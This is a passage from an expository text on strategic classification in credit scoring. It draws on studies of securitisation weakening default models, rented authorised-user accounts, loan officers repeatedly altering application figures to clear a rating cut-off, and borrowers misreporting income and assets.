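Even if selection changes the data smoothly, it can mislead a lender that retrains its model on that data. The lender wants to know how likely an applicant with a given score is to default, but its records include only the default rate among people with that score whom it accepted, and these may be unusually good risks.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who score from 615 to 619 and 1,000 who score from 620 to 624. If it lent to all of them, 10 per cent of the lower group and 9 per cent of the upper group would default. Instead, it investigates everyone in the lower group and rejects the riskier half, of whom 15 per cent would have defaulted. It lends to the other half, of whom 5 per cent default. It accepts everyone in the upper group without investigation.

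The file now contains 500 loans from the lower group with 25 defaults, and 1,000 loans from the upper group with 90 defaults. A model refitted to this file will predict a lower risk of default at a score of 617 than at 622. If the lender therefore stops investigating people in the lower group, their default rate will double to 10 per cent.

Requiring the points to rise with the score, as the Federal Reserve did for each feature in its scorecards, doesn't solve the problem. The model would then merge the two groups and predict a default rate of 7.7 per cent for both. That rate is too low for the upper group, and it will be too low for the lower group once the investigations stop.

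Here D(θ) depends on the lender's rule even though no applicant has changed anything. The data don't include the result of each investigation. If a lender recorded those results as a feature and kept data on some applicants it would normally reject, it could separate the effect of the score from the effect of its own checks. An investor who buys the loans can't, because the lender passes on the score but not what its staff learned about the borrower.

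### When lenders stopped gathering other information

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied what happened to default models as securitisation spread. Lenders securitised about 30 per cent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006. Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, which a lender can pass on to an investor, from soft information, such as a loan officer's judgement that the applicant may soon lose her job, which an investor can't verify.

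In a simplified version of their argument, a lender stops gathering soft information once it sells enough of its loans. Suppose investigating an applicant costs the lender $100 and would save it $300 on average if it kept every loan. The lender sells a share α of its loans, at prices that can't depend on whether it investigated. Investigation then saves it only 300(1 − α) dollars per applicant, so the lender stops investigating once α exceeds two-thirds. The people who get loans at each score now include bad risks whom the lender would previously have turned away.

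Interest rates should therefore follow the hard information more closely, and they did. In 1997 the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates on securitised subprime loans, rising to almost 50 per cent by 2006. Borrowers with the same score also came to pay more similar rates, especially at scores below 600, where soft information should matter most.

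Rajan and colleagues then built a model to predict defaults, much like those that rating agencies used. They fitted a logistic regression to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans. Its features were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether there was a penalty for early repayment, with separate coefficients for borrowers with little documentation. They kept the coefficients fixed, predicted which loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years, and compared the predictions with the actual defaults.

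The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders securitised more of their loans. The error was larger for borrowers with low scores and for those who had put little of their own money into the house. It was smaller for borrowers with full documentation, about whom lenders had less soft information to lose. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to only the earlier part of the low-securitisation period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged about zero, so the original model did not fail merely because the loans were newer than its data.

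Falling house prices are a rival explanation for the model's errors. Many mortgage researchers think that borrowers defaulted about as often as one would have expected given the fall in prices, and that forecasters' main mistake was failing to foresee it. But the model also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. About half of the error remained even after Rajan and colleagues repeatedly refitted the model on more recent loans and gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, which no forecaster could have known.

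Securitisation may not explain all of that half. Default models have also failed in periods when private securitisation hardly existed. Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how much each lender sold, so they compared years rather than lenders. Many other things in the mortgage market changed over those years.

If their explanation is even partly right, this is a case of Goodhart's law produced by lenders' behavior. The link between scores and defaults held while lenders also used other information to turn away bad risks. It weakened when investors relied on the score and lenders had little reason to look further. In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues say lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the facts reported to investors, even when unreported facts pointed to a worse borrower. In terms of strategic classification, investors then took the lender's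 usual role, and lenders took the applicants' role.

The errors grew over several years, but individual lenders may not have responded gradually. In the simplified argument, each lender stops investigating all at once when its share of sold loans passes a threshold. Rajan and colleagues expect that some lenders shifted to selling most of their loans earlier than others, which would make the market change steadily even if each lender had switched abruptly.

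## How applicants raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers

The jumps in the loan files at 620 came mainly from lenders. Borrowers also change what lenders see, and the best-documented way is to become an authorised user on someone else's credit card. An authorised user may spend on the card but isn't liable for the bill. The card's whole history then appears on the user's credit record, including the years before they were added. If a mother adds her 20-year-old daughter to a card she opened in 1998, the daughter's record can show an account opened before she was born.

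### Why scoring models counted other people's histories

The rule on authorised users was meant to protect married women. In the early 1970s many women couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve implemented it through Regulation B. Since 1975, lenders that report to the credit agencies have had to include spouses who are authorised users, and lenders that use credit histories have had to consider those accounts when the information is available.

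The rule came to cover everybody because, as Avery and colleagues explain, lenders generally report all authorised users without marking which ones are spouses. A scoring model therefore can't distinguish a wife from a nephew or a stranger, and the only way to be sure of including wives' accounts is to include every authorised user's. FICO scores traditionally gave an authorised-user account the same weight as a person's own.

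By 2003, 35 per cent of people with a credit score had at least one authorised-user account. The share was 54 per cent among married women and 43 per cent among married men. Few people depended on these accounts, though, since they outnumbered a person's own accounts in only 1.3 per cent of records.

In 2007 firms began selling customers places as authorized users on strangers' credit cards, a practice known as piggybacking. Customers paid between $1,000 and $2,000, and a cardholder who rented out an account could earn about $200 a month. The customer received neither the card nor its number, so she couldn't spend on it. This is close to a pure case of gaming, because the fee is the only change to her finances.

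### How much an extra account could add

Avery and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. They took the Federal Reserve's sample of credit records from June 2003, of which 232,467 contained enough information to score, and added an imaginary card to each. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with the Federal Reserve's three-scorecard model.

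Avery and colleagues set the card's age and limit at the 90th percentile for real cards to get a reasonable upper bound on the gain. The average score rose by 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimate that each of these points equals roughly five FICO points, so the average gain was about 35 FICO points.

The table gives the results for several groups. "Subprime" here means a score below about 24. The last column is the share of subprime borrowers who moved into a better band because of the card.

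| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | 53.7 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Two or more recent delinquencies | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

The hypothetical card raised scores most for people with short or thin credit records. One more card barely changes the score of someone who already has a dozen, but for a new borrower this card was the oldest account by at least 14 years. People with two or more recent delinquencies gained nearly as much as the average, but their scores started so low that few of them left the subprime band.

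About 1 per cent of people lost points when they gained a spotless account. Some of them had so few accounts that the model scored them on its "thin" scorecard, and the extra account moved them to the "dirty" one, where their old problems counted for more. Among people with two or fewer accounts, 5.5 per cent lost more than 7.5 points. Commercial scores often have more scorecards (VantageScore had 12), so Avery and colleagues suspect that their model understates how often this happens. To be sure of gaining points, a customer would have to know which scorecard she was on and which one she would move to.

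### Where the renters would end up

Avery and colleagues found that the gain also depended on the starting score. It averaged 10 points for people who started near 4, 4.5 for those near 24, almost 13 for those near 43, and zero for those around 94. People with the same starting score could gain quite different amounts, because the card changes several features at once and each feature adds points in steps.

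This makes renting a poor way to land exactly on a cut-off. In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants at every score and a cut-off of 620. Everyone from 600 to 619 rents an account and gains between 10 and 50 points, with the gains spread evenly across that range. In the usual model, these 2,000 people would best-respond by moving to exactly 620. Renting, however, spreads them between 610 and 669, and no score has more than about 150 applicants.

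The spike is gone, but the number of applicants still jumps at 620. There are now about 25 applicants at each score just below 620 and about 125 at each score just above it, because everybody below the cut-off rented an account and nobody above it did. If only one in fifty of those below had rented, the figures would be 98.5 and 100.5, and no lender would notice the difference.

### Smaller gains than the sellers promised

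The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, sued RCA Credit Services, which told customers that piggybacking would raise their scores into the 700s. Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, recounts that a FICO scientist testified for the agency. His simulations showed that adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring records rarely raised their scores into the 700s within a short time. The court ruled against RCA.

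Duque-Ribeiro ran FICO's scores business, which depends on lenders' trust that people can't easily cheat the score, and his account gives no figures. But the result agrees with Avery and colleagues' simulation, in which fewer than 1 per cent of subprime borrowers became prime. The result refutes RCA's claim but doesn't show that renting is useless, because a borrower with a score of 612 needs only eight more points, not ninety, to meet a mortgage lender's cut-off of 620.

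Some recent figures on real people show smaller gains than either simulation would suggest. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, looked at about 5,000 people with scores from 620 to 659 who became authorised users between December 2024 and February 2025. Within three months, the average score rose from 639 to 642 among those whose overall card utilisation fell, and dropped from 639 to 605 among those whose utilisation rose.

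These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so we can't attribute the 34-point loss to the added card. Some people may have joined a relative's card because they were short of money and were also running up debts of their own. But a gain of 3 points is far below the simulated average of about 35. Most people presumably join whatever card a relative has, rather than one chosen for its age and limit.

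### Whether the higher scores are deserved

A relative's card may be evidence of how likely a borrower is to repay. She may have helped pay it off, or the relative may be ready to help her if she gets into trouble. If so, a model that counts the card should predict repayment better than one that ignores it.

Avery and colleagues tested this by refitting their model without authorised-user accounts and comparing how well the two versions predicted repayment on accounts opened in the second half of 2003. One of their two measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest amount by which the share of bad payers at or below a given score exceeds the share of good payers at or below it. It was 57.1 percentage points with the authorised-user accounts and 57.0 without them. The other measure also barely changed.

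For people with two or fewer accounts of their own, the drop was larger, from 42.7 to 40.2. But for people with three to five accounts, the model without authorised-user accounts did better by this measure, at 53.6 against 51.6. So authorised-user accounts seem to carry a little information, mostly about people with very thin files, and even the evidence for that is mixed.

All of these records also date from 2003, four years before firms began to rent out accounts. Most of the authorised users in them had been added for ordinary reasons. If many of the users in a later sample had paid to be added, the same feature would predict less well, and leaving it out might even improve predictions. Avery and colleagues couldn't measure how many people rent, because a rented account looks like any other in the agencies' files.

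Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analysed 16 years of credit data on young adults whose relatives had added them to a card as authorised users. According to Money's *The Benefits of 'Nepo Baby' Credit Scores Don't Last Forever, Study Finds* (2026), these young adults had scores about 30 points higher than others their age, despite having no credit activity of their own. The advantage, which the researchers call "nepo credit", ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long the young person had been an authorised user.

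Being an authorised user on a relative's card helped people get loans. They were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get approval for a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. They were also 0.5 to 0.8 points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who had started with the same score but without a relative's card. For those with long authorised-user histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. The authorised users' scores fell over the next few years to reflect this, but by then many had their loans.

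Comparing people with equal scores is the right way to find out whether a score is inflated. If a relative's card had made young people as safe as their new scores implied, the two groups would have fallen behind on payments equally often. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that people who reach a feature value will repay as others with that value have in the past, and that assumption fails here.

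Some of the 30 points may have been deserved. Suppose that 8 per cent of ordinary borrowers who start at 680 fall seriously behind, and 10 per cent of those who start at 650. Suppose also that being added to a relative's card raises some people's scores from 650 to 680, and 8.7 per cent of them fall behind. They are riskier than others at 680 but safer than others at 650, so the right score for them would be about 670. If the rate at 650 were also 8.7 per cent, they would deserve no increase. The reported differences are consistent with both cases.

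The example also shows how the two studies can both be right. A family's card can carry some information, as Avery and colleagues found for thin files, but a score gives it too much weight if it treats it like the borrower's own card. A rented card gives the lender no information about the borrower's family. The two look the same on her record, although only the family's card justifies any of the increase in her score.

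### FICO 8 and the sellers who stayed in business

Lenders and investors noticed the problem quickly. Avery and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts on the records of people who had defaulted on their mortgages despite high FICO scores. FICO then released a redesigned score, FICO 8, which gives less weight to authorised-user accounts. Duque-Ribeiro says the company designed it to protect lenders from rented accounts.

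TransUnion worked on the same problem. Its patent, *Systems and methods for minimizing effects of authorized user credit tradelines* (Becker, 2013), describes ways to identify authorized-user accounts and adjust for their effect, using one person's file or several. ("Tradeline" is the industry's word for an account on a credit record.) Comparing files could help because a card with a dozen unrelated users looks suspicious even if nothing on any one user's record does. The patent doesn't show how well the method worked.

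In the theory's terms, FICO changed θ in response to gaming, and applicants could then respond to the new θ. To measure their response, we would need to know how many people rented accounts before and after the change, and how many points a rented account added under each version. Neither figure seems to be public, but the business survived. In *Authorized User Marketplaces* (Blumenfeld, 2019), a co-founder of the fraud-detection firm SentiLink reported seeing applicants with artificially high scores over the previous year, and named bought accounts as one of the most common causes. Kratovil's *Mitigating the challenges of 'piggybacking'* describes polished online shops that sell accounts openly.

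Kratovil also works for SentiLink, which has an interest in making the problem look large. He says about half of synthetic identities, which are invented people with made-up combinations of name, birth date and Social Security number, have at least one authorised-user account. In 2003, 11 per cent of people with two or fewer accounts of their own had one. They are a closer comparison than all scored people, of whom 35 per cent had one, because an invented person has little real history.

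A lower weight might not end the trade in rented accounts. The Rice and Wisconsin–Madison researchers estimate that 30 extra points save roughly $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000, and $340 on a five-year car loan of $25,000. At a fee of $1,500, renting an account would lose money on the car loan but could save almost nine times the fee on the mortgage. If savings are proportional to the size of the mortgage, they exceed the fee on any mortgage above about $40,000. If FICO halved the gain to 15 points, and the savings halved too, that threshold would rise to about $80,000, which is still below the size of most American mortgages.

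The calculation is crude, because it combines fees from the late 2000s with recent interest costs and ignores how long borrowers wait for the savings. It still suggests that scorers would have to cut the weight of rented accounts nearly to zero before most home buyers lost the incentive to rent them. Lenders also adopted FICO 8 at different times, and mortgage lenders kept using older versions for many years, so a home buyer could still profit from a loophole that FICO had closed in its newer score.

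Scorers can't drop authorised-user accounts without side effects. When Avery and colleagues refitted their model without them, authorised users' scores fell by only 0.3 points on average, but those with two or fewer accounts of their own lost 5.2. Regulation B still protects spouses, and Kratovil notes that a card issuer which accepts spouses as authorised users may not turn away others. Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?* recommends joining a responsible person's card to build a credit history. A parent might allow this as a favour, but it counts as abuse when a stranger does so for money.

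Kratovil suggests that lenders who suspect an applicant has rented an account check the applicant's income, which can't be rented, with the tax authorities. He has anecdotal evidence that such applicants also exaggerate their earnings.

### Removing true debts

Applicants can also remove damaging information from their records. In "credit washing", which Kratovil mentions as a related fraud, a borrower falsely tells the credit agencies that an identity thief ran up one of her debts. American law normally gives an agency four business days to block a debt after it receives an identity-theft report with the required documents. The rule exists to help real victims quickly, just as Regulation B exists because married women needed credit histories.

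Successfully disputing a debt with a false claim could raise a score more abruptly than an extra card would. If that debt was the only thing keeping a borrower on the "dirty" scorecard in the Federal Reserve's model, removing it could move her to the "clean" one, which uses a different equation. The change may not last, because the agency can restore the debt if it finds that the claim was false.

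We know much less about how common false disputes are, and how often they succeed, than we do about the use of authorised users. Language models can write a plausible dispute letter in seconds, which has presumably made false claims easier to make, but we can't infer from that alone that more people make them. The legal risk may always have deterred people more than the effort of writing the letter, since a false identity-theft report can be a crime.

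### Sudden changes for individuals, slow ones for the population

All of these methods change a person's record all at once. When her mother's card appears on an applicant's file, her score may rise by 30 points in a month. But people aren't all added to a card in the same month. *Money* reports that about 16 per cent of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

That is an increase of about half a percentage point a year. If each new authorised user gains 30 points and nobody else's score changes, the average score of 21-year-olds has risen by a little over 2 points in total, or about 0.15 points a year. Because every change is upwards, the earth mover's distance between the old and new score distributions equals the rise in the average. A year-to-year comparison of all 21-year-olds' scores would not show the individual jumps.

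The same reasoning applies to any method that spreads gradually. Let P be the distribution of scores if nobody uses the method, Q the distribution if everyone does, and a(t) the share of people who use it at time t. If users are otherwise like everyone else, the population at time t is

(1 − a(t))P + a(t)Q,

and between times s and t it moves by |a(t) − a(s)| × W₁(P, Q). However far apart P and Q are, the population changes slowly as long as a(t) does. Parents learn of the trick from a friend or a bank at different times, and their children reach the right age in different years. A popular video or a cheap app could shorten all this to a few weeks, so the slowness isn't guaranteed.

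This is smoothness over time, whereas the retraining theorem requires smoothness in θ. The growth since 2010 doesn't seem to be a response to any matching change in how scores treat relatives' cards. If anything, FICO had reduced their weight. Rented accounts are a clearer example, because FICO scores had given authorised-user accounts full weight for years before anyone built a business on renting them out. The same rule produced different populations in 2000 and 2008. A distribution map D(θ) can't represent this, because it allows only one population for each model.

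An invented example shows how much the delay can matter. A lender adopts a new rule under which 40 per cent of its applicants could gain 30 points by some new method. Nobody knows about the method at first, but each month 5 per cent of the applicants in this group who aren't yet using it discover it and start.

| Months since the new rule | Applicants using the method | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
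| 3 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 18.4% | 5.5 |
| 36 | 33.7% | 10.1 |
| 60 | 38.2% | 11.4 |
| Eventually | 40.0% | 12.0 |

A lender that measured the response after one quarter would see a seventh of the eventual total. Its data would keep shifting for years even though its rule stayed the same. If the lender changed the rule again after six months, it couldn't easily separate the response to the new rule from the late response to the old one.

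Such a lender may also be wrong about whether retraining will settle down. In the earlier example, borrowers miss 1 + εθ payments a year when the lender predicts θ, and retraining diverges if ε is 1.5. Suppose that borrowers now close only a seventh of the gap between their current and eventual behavior each quarter. The lender's predictions would still rise without limit, though more slowly. But if the lender raised θ by 1 and looked at the data a quarter later, missed payments would have risen by only about 0.21. It would therefore estimate ε at 0.21, well below the threshold of 1, and expect quick convergence.

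A delay can also hide a true discontinuity. Suppose every renter pays the same fee and expects the same saving, and the scorer cuts the weight on rented accounts just enough to make the saving smaller than the fee. Everybody eventually stops renting, so the long-run population changes abruptly at that weight. But if people learn that renting no longer saves them money only when their current rental ends or a friend tells them, the share of renters falls gradually over months or years. The lender's quarterly data would look the same as if the response were smooth.

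Real renters differ in how much they would save, which is a better reason to expect a smooth long-run response. On the crude figures above, if the fee rises from $1,500 to $1,600, the smallest mortgage on which renting pays rises from about $40,000 to $42,000. Only people who want to borrow between those amounts would change their minds. This argument concerns θ itself and would hold even if everyone learned of the change on the same day.

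## When the person entering the data can see the cut-off

A borrower who pays to be added to a stranger's credit card waits weeks to see her new score, and may not know what score she needs. The loan officer who enters her application into the bank's computer learns the result almost at once, and if the application fails, he can change a figure and try again.

### A bank that kept every attempt

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers at a major European bank from May 2008 to June 2010. Of these applications, 116,969 became loans. The bank rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and its computer rejected any rated worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection. But they could alter the data and ask for a new rating as often as they liked,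 and one application went through 69 attempts.

The rating came from five scores, which the bank added up and converted into a probability of default:

p = 1/(1 + exp(α + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)),

where α is a constant and a higher score means a lower risk. Four of the scores were largely out of the officer's reach. One came from an outside credit bureau, one from facts such as age and sex, and two from the customer's history with the bank. The fifth, the financial score, used the customer's income, costs, assets and liabilities as the officer had entered them.

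Officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. A successful application earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving the rating of an already passing loan by one class, so the reward was close to the all-or-nothing benefit in the standard model of gaming. The bank checked the paperwork only later, for a random sample of loans.

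The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt on each application. One little-used risk-management system kept all 442,255 attempts, and officers generally didn't know that it did.

### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

Berg and colleagues print the full record of one application from 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11. The customer wanted €4,000. The officer entered the same assets (€1,800) and monthly costs (€1,080) every time and changed only two figures.

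| Time | Monthly income (€) | Liabilities (€) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 4:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 4:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 4:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The extra €50 of income could have been an honest correction, but it is hard to explain the changes in debts that way, since they fell by €13,000, rose by €9,000 and fell by €9,000 again within two minutes. The officer may have entered debts of €19,000 to see whether a smaller lie would be enough.

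Liabilities were a good figure to change because the bank's financial score depended mainly on two ratios, assets divided by liabilities and income minus costs divided by liabilities. Cutting the liabilities from €23,000 to €10,000 raised the first ratio from 7.8 to 18 per cent. With the extra €50, the second rose from 3.6 to 8.7 per cent. To raise the second ratio that far through income alone, the officer would have had to enter about €3,080 a month, and he had to file a salary certificate with the loan agreement, whereas leaving out a debt requires no document.

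This officer didn't need to know the formula. In the model of noisy response, applicants misjudge the cut-off, but an officer who can keep testing figures on the computer removes most of that error. Even so, when 19,000 failed, this officer went straight back to the figure that had worked, without looking for the exact point between 10,000 and 19,000 at which the application would pass.

### The attempts follow the cut-off

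Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009 it tightened the cut-off to 11, because its managers were worried about the European economy. It did not change the rating formula, the bonus scheme or the officers' targets, so officers had to lend as much as before to a smaller pool of acceptable customers.

The table gives the average number of attempts per application, according to the rating it received at the first attempt.

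| First rating | Cut-off at 14 | Cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Under the old rule, the average number of attempts jumped at the cut-off of 14, from 2.09 for applications that just passed to 3.23 for those that just failed. Under the new rule, the jump at 14 disappeared and a new one appeared at 11, from 1.93 to 2.76. Like teachers who regrade exams that fall just short of a pass, the officers put their effort where it could change the result. After allowing for loan size, the customer's rating and differences between officers, Berg and colleagues estimate that failing at the first attempt led to roughly 30 per cent more attempts.

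The recession can't easily explain this pattern. If officers had simply become more desperate in 2009, they should have made more attempts on all failing applications. Instead, they made fewer on those that started at 15, which now missed the cut-off by four classes rather than one.

The officers kept trying even with hopeless cases. Under the new rule, applications that started at 24, the worst rating, still got 2.4 attempts on average. The standard model assumes that officers optimise perfectly, so one who knew the formula would correct a near miss once and leave a hopeless case alone.

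### Corrections or lies

Some of these changes must have been honest corrections, because people mistype figures and customers remember a savings account they forgot to mention, but several findings suggest that many were not.

Officers changed the data mainly when they stood to gain from it. Among applications that passed at the first attempt, the average rating hardly changed between the first attempt and the last. Among those that failed at first, it improved by 0.63 classes, and almost all of the improvement came from the financial score, which rose by 0.19. In the bank's formula, an increase of that size cuts the estimated odds of default by about a sixth. The score from the outside credit bureau rose by only 0.007, which could easily be chance. So a smooth distribution of credit-bureau scores doesn't guarantee that officers haven't manipulated the other figures on the application.

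About 16 per cent of the applications that failed at first ended up passing, which is roughly 5,600 applications, or one per officer over two years. Only 0.4 per cent of those that passed at first ended up failing. An officer with a passing application has no reason to look for his own mistakes, so the comparison is a little unfair, but this uneven checking would bias the data even if every correction were true.

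Berg and colleagues' best evidence comes from default rates. If an officer has corrected an error, the customer should be no more likely to default than her final rating implies, however many attempts the officer made. The table shows the percentage of loans that defaulted within a year.

| Final rating | Cut-off at 14: one or two attempts | Cut-off at 14: more than two | Cut-off at 11: one or two attempts | Cut-off at 11: more than two |
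|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.96 | 2.51 | 2.77 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.37 | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| 11 | 4.75 | 5.83 | 7.83 | 10.11 |
| 12 | 5.20 | 5.69 | – | – |
| 13 | 7.76 | 6.35 | – | – |
| 14 | 7.09 | 12.15 | – | – |

At the old cut-off, 12.15 per cent of the loans with more than two attempts defaulted, against 7.09 per cent of the others. At the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11 and 7.83 per cent. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001 or less). At the other ratings, the differences are smaller and go in both directions. The most telling evidence is at rating 11, where the difference became clear only once 11 was the lowest passing rating.

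These comparisons probably understate the problem. An officer who fails once, deletes a debt and passes has made only two attempts, so his loan is counted as unmanipulated. After the change, default rates for loans with one or two attempts rose by about 40 per cent at ratings 9 and 10, and by 65 per cent at rating 11. The rise at ratings 9 and 10 may reflect the recession. Quick manipulation could explain some of the extra rise at rating 11, although the recession may also have hit weaker borrowers harder.

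Other results support this. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had made his attempts in quick succession, and when he had lowered the customer's reported liabilities or costs. Increases in reported assets or income, which need documents, had no such effect. Berg and colleagues also say, without giving the figures, that the first rating predicted default but the later change did not. If so, the changes were gaming in the strict sense, because they improved the customer's rating without improving her chance of repaying.

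Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, estimate that manipulation cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity. They find manipulation among officers generally, and more of it towards the end of the year among those who had been performing badly. The bonus depended on a year's lending, which would explain the timing. The same cut-off therefore produced different data in December than in June, and a distribution map D(θ) can't represent that difference unless θ includes the time of year.

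### What the first and last attempts show

The number of applications at each rating depends heavily on which attempt one counts. Berg and colleagues tested for a jump in the density of first ratings at the cut-off and found no sign of one. They argue that officers had no reason to falsify the first attempt because they didn't know anyone could see it.

That argument is incomplete, because an officer who has learned what passes could enter a passing figure on the first attempt. Berg and colleagues themselves suggest that experienced officers need fewer attempts to get the rating they want. Their test is also imprecise. Even for the period after the change, it couldn't rule out a jump of about a fifth in either direction.

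The published counts allow another check. If officers had learned to falsify the first attempt, applications starting at 12 should have become scarcer relative to those starting at 11 once the cut-off moved to 11. The number at 12 for every 100 at 11 did fall, from 63 to 58. But the number at 14 for every 100 at 13 also fell, from 77 to 70, although both ratings now failed. The first decline therefore looks like part of a general shift towards better applicants, and first attempts seem to have been mostly honest.

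The last attempts must be distributed differently from the first. After the change, 29,461 applications failed at first. If 16 per cent of them eventually passed, as in the whole sample, and all of these stopped at 11, the number at 11 would rise from 16,101 on the first attempt to about 20,800 on the last, an increase of almost 30 per cent. Some of those that passed presumably went past 11, so the true increase would be smaller.

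A researcher with only the first attempts would conclude that the population doesn't react to the cut-off. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempts, and a researcher with only those might see the spike but couldn't tell who was in it. A bank that refits its model on such files trains it on the altered figures.

There was no empty gap below the cut-off, even in the last attempts. Even if all 5,600 applications that went from failing to passing had started at rating 12 after the change, two-fifths of the 9,334 applications that started there would remain. In the standard model, every application worth pushing over the cut-off gets pushed over, so many of these near misses must not have been worth it. Some officers were surely honest or afraid of the random checks, and some customers had ratings that depended mainly on facts the officer couldn't alter.

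### How far D(θ) moved

Let θ be the worst rating that the bank accepts. The bank changed θ from 14 to 11 on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any particular applicant, and the manipulation moved with it. Researchers can therefore observe the response under two rules, which is about as close as research on lending has come to seeing D(θ) change. The simulations on real credit records had to assume a response of this kind.

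The published figures also give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Of the applications that arrived after the change, 17.2 per cent started at 12 or worse and would fail under the new cut-off of 11, while 6.0 per cent started at 15 or worse and would have failed under the old cut-off of 14. If failing applications improve by 0.63 classes on average under either rule, officers improve the average rating of the whole population by 0.04 classes under the old cut-off and 0.11 under the new one.

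The earth mover's distance between the two final populations is at least the difference between these figures, 0.07, and at most about their sum, 0.15. So moving the cut-off by three classes shifted the ratings by roughly a tenth of a class, or a few hundredths of a class per class the cut-off moved. The response was conspicuous at the cut-off but small across the whole population, because most applicants were far from it.

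The calculation covers only the ratings. The change also affected the bank's repayment data, because the bank stopped lending to anyone with a final rating of 12 to 14 and could no longer see whether such applicants would repay. The recorded liabilities in euros also changed, by amounts that depend on which debts officers chose to leave out.

The study also cannot show what would happen after a very small change in the rule, because the bank moved its cut-off only once and could not have moved it by less than a whole class. The sensitivity condition even holds automatically for the ratings themselves. There are 24 possible ratings, so they can never move by more than 23 classes, and two different cut-offs are always at least one class apart, so ε = 23 is large enough whatever the officers do. Finding a real discontinuity would have required the bank to set its cut-off on the underlying probability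 of default and change it from, say, 5 to 4.99 per cent.

Whole rating classes also make it hard to see how precisely officers aimed. The application of 4 May passed with liabilities of 10,000 and might have passed with 15,000, but it would be rated 11 in either case. A spike at 11 may therefore consist of applications spread over a range of default probabilities, much as renting an account spreads borrowers over a range of scores.

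### Borrowers who misreport their own figures

Borrowers also exaggerate the figures they report themselves. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, compared with an average delinquency rate of 20 per cent in the sample. The difference was more than 40 points when nobody had verified the assets.

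Differences this large imply a lot of misreporting. Suppose honest borrowers just above a threshold become delinquent at the average rate of 20 per cent. For the whole group's rate to reach 45 per cent, at least 31 per cent of its members must have misreported, even if every misreporter became delinquent. By the same reasoning, at least half of the borrowers with unverified assets just above a threshold must have misreported. These bounds are crude, but they show that innocent rounding, such as reporting $99,800 as $100,000, can't explain all of the bunching.

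A round number isn't necessarily a lender's cut-off, though. Borrowers may feel that $100,000 looks better than $97,000. In that case they would report the same figures whatever rule the lender used, and ε would be zero despite the spike. Garmaise's result is good evidence of false reporting, but we can't infer much from it about how false reporting changes when the rule does.

Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts*, did observe a rule change. In Canada, people who can't pay their debts may offer their creditors a plan to repay part of them. Which plans creditors will accept depends on the debtor's "surplus income", roughly monthly income minus permitted expenses and an allowance for the family. From September 2009, a debtor with a surplus of $200 had to pay $1,200 more over the life of the plan than one with $199.

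Debtors soon noticed the cut-off. Mikhed and colleagues estimate that 7.9 per cent of the plans filed after the reform with a surplus just below $200 were manipulated. These debtors were less likely than others to default on their plans, whereas manipulation at the European bank was associated with more default. If they had really earned less, they should have struggled more, so it is more likely that they had unreported income, which helped them keep up the payments. Creditors lost an estimated 12 to 36 per cent of what they would have received on each manipulated plan.

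A lender that looks for gaming by checking for unexpected defaults would therefore miss cases like these. Canadian creditors didn't generally reject suspicious plans more often, but they did when the debtor claimed a low income and owned valuable assets.

### Borrowers who really borrow less

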